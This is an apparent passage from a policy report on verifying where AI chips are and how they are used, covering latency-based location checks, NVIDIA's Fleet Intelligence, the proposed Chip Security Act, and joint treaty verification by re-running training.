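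The owner can delay a reply to make a chip look further away but can't make it look closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one shows very little about where it is. If a congested network stretched the reply to 40 milliseconds, the fibre limit would be 4,000 km, and an honest operator in Kuala Lumpur could no longer show that its chip wasn't in Shanghai. Using several landmarks narrows the area, but the method is still suited to identifying regions and large countries and can't distinguish between two towns on either side of a border.

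The chip also has to answer quickly, because every millisecond of calculation adds 100 km to the fibre limit. The full attestation that Schambach and colleagues timed at 1.16 seconds would give a limit of 116,000 km, almost three times the Earth's circumference. A location check therefore needs its own exchange, in which the chip gives a very short answer that only it could calculate and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

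Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term and cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari still worries that an adversary might build special equipment to fake locations on a large scale. A copied key seems a more immediate danger, because a program with the key of a GPU in Shanghai could run next to the landmark in Singapore and respond in the GPU's place.

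Even a perfect location check does not identify who is using the chip. A company in a restricted country can rent GPUs elsewhere without importing anything. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses such remote access, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Enforcing it depends mainly on checking customers' identities.

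### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Some governments might use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software to check compliance with rules on AI compute. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 for operators to monitor their GPUs. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out GPUs, known as "neoclouds", to use the software to verify the identity and location of their hardware in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. NVIDIA said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs but did not say how many it had sold. It also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

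On each server, the operator installs an open-source program that sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. According to NVIDIA's technical introduction, the program collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to the company's remote attestation service once a day or on request. Operators can view their GPUs by site, based on where they enrolled each server.

That introduction describes no test of whether the enrolled site is the real one. A signed report from the GPU does not prove that the location the operator entered is correct. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites earlier coverage that NVIDIA was developing software to estimate location partly from network delays. But according to TecnoAndroid, NVIDIA's November announcement gave neither a start date for the requirement nor the method for checking location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs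 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has disclosed no penalty for operators who don't comply.

Fleet Intelligence also cannot attest some important machines. It attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so it can collect temperature readings from an H100 but cannot verify the chip's identity. An NVIDIA installation guide further limits attestation to systems that are not in confidential mode. A neocloud that rents out confidential GPUs would therefore need another way to prove their identity to an auditor, even though these are the GPUs that provide attestation to customers.

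Before the November announcement, NVIDIA had reportedly made enrolment a condition for new official partners in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that the original voluntary version would do little against smuggling because operators could decline it. The new requirement removes that option for honest neoclouds. A smuggler can still leave the program off, and NVIDIA would then know that a GPU was missing but not where it was.

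### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring some kind of location control by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

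It was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Eastland notes that Congress has done so every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In the March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Location checks based on timed signals are only one option. The department would choose among the options and have a year to impose the requirement. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the March version did not force manufacturers to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it let the department waive parts of the rules if they would harm American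 competitiveness.

Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move undeclared chips out beforehand, or borrow chips to replace those it has sold. The department could fix this by writing rules that require audits at short notice. Combining audits with signals would also help, because an audit finds chips that never respond to a signal, and a signal can show that a chip moved the week after an audit.

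### The argument over mandated controls

Researchers who favour hardware verification point out that AI chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because they are physical, few factories make them, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. Ansari quotes an earlier study by Baker, who argued that with enough preparation the problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. Mueller, whom Ansari also cites, is much more sceptical and regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing, which no government could control without controlling all distributed computing.

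Chip manufacturers object to having to build the controls. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could do it. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

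NVIDIA's decision three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for tracking cooperative customers. "Untested" is still fair, because a monitoring program that an operator installs willingly is much easier to build than a check that works against a dishonest owner.

The industry has stronger arguments than infeasibility. Customers may fear that a manufacturer able to locate a chip could also disable it. NVIDIA built its monitoring software without the ability to switch off a GPU, which Jacobs describes as an attempt to calm fears of a back door. The claim that strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers also has some support. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival country's own chip development, while lax ones allow constant evasion.

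Off-switches deserve more of this opposition than location checks do. Some researchers want chips to need a regularly renewed licence, without which a GPU might fall to 1% of its normal performance. A regulator could then withhold the licence, much as a model owner withholds a decryption key. But the issuer could also shut down another country's data centres, and so could anyone who stole the licensing key. A location check that leads to an inspection carries much less of that risk.

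### Would joint verification satisfy a distrustful state?

A state that does not trust American companies has little reason to accept NVIDIA's root certificate as the basis for verifying a treaty. Suppose state A makes the chips, state B buys them, and each has promised to limit its training runs. A can rely on evidence about B's chips, because A's own manufacturer issued their certificates. B cannot rely on evidence about A's chips in the same way, because A's government could order the manufacturer to certify a program that answers attestation requests in place of a real GPU, while the GPU does other work that B cannot see.

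The two states could share a verifier, or each could run its own copy on the same evidence. This would prevent either side from misreporting a result or secretly changing the policy. It would also stop A from making B look guilty by switching off a service. But both copies would still rely on A's manufacturer, so both would accept a false certificate.

For a stronger check, inspectors from both states could together pick chips at random from a delivery, take some apart and compare them with the agreed design. They could then sign the device keys of the rest with certificates from both states. After that, A could not add a fake chip to the list. Open designs such as Caliptra would give the inspectors a reference for checking the chips, and reproducible firmware would give them one for the software.

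The sample would reveal a chip that differs from the others but might miss a flaw that all of them share. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from a state, because attacking chips one at a time is too slow. Joint inspection therefore answers only part of the objection, and only if A's manufacturer agrees to the unusual step of giving B the designs of its most valuable products.

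Shavit's proposal, which Ansari describes, avoids much of the problem by reducing how much hardware both sides have to trust. During training, the chips save hashes of the model's weights at intervals, and the developer keeps a record of the data it used. Inspectors later choose some of these intervals and repeat the training on a neutral cluster that both states trust. If the resulting weights match the original ones closely enough, the developer probably did the training it declared.

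On the earlier figures, repeating 1% of a 29-day run that used 10,000 accelerators would take 100 accelerators 29 days. Two states could realistically inspect 100 chips in detail and guard them together. They could also use older chips that both understand well, if they accept a longer wait.

Repeating the calculation on a neutral cluster seems the most promising answer to the root-certificate objection, because a false certificate on the original machines would not make the repeated calculation match the reported result. The methods are still immature, and Shavit leaves efficient protocols with proven security to future work. The developer would also have to put its weights and data on the neutral cluster, so the cluster needs strong protection. Inspectors can repeat only the runs that a developer records, so both states would still have to allow searches for undeclared chips.
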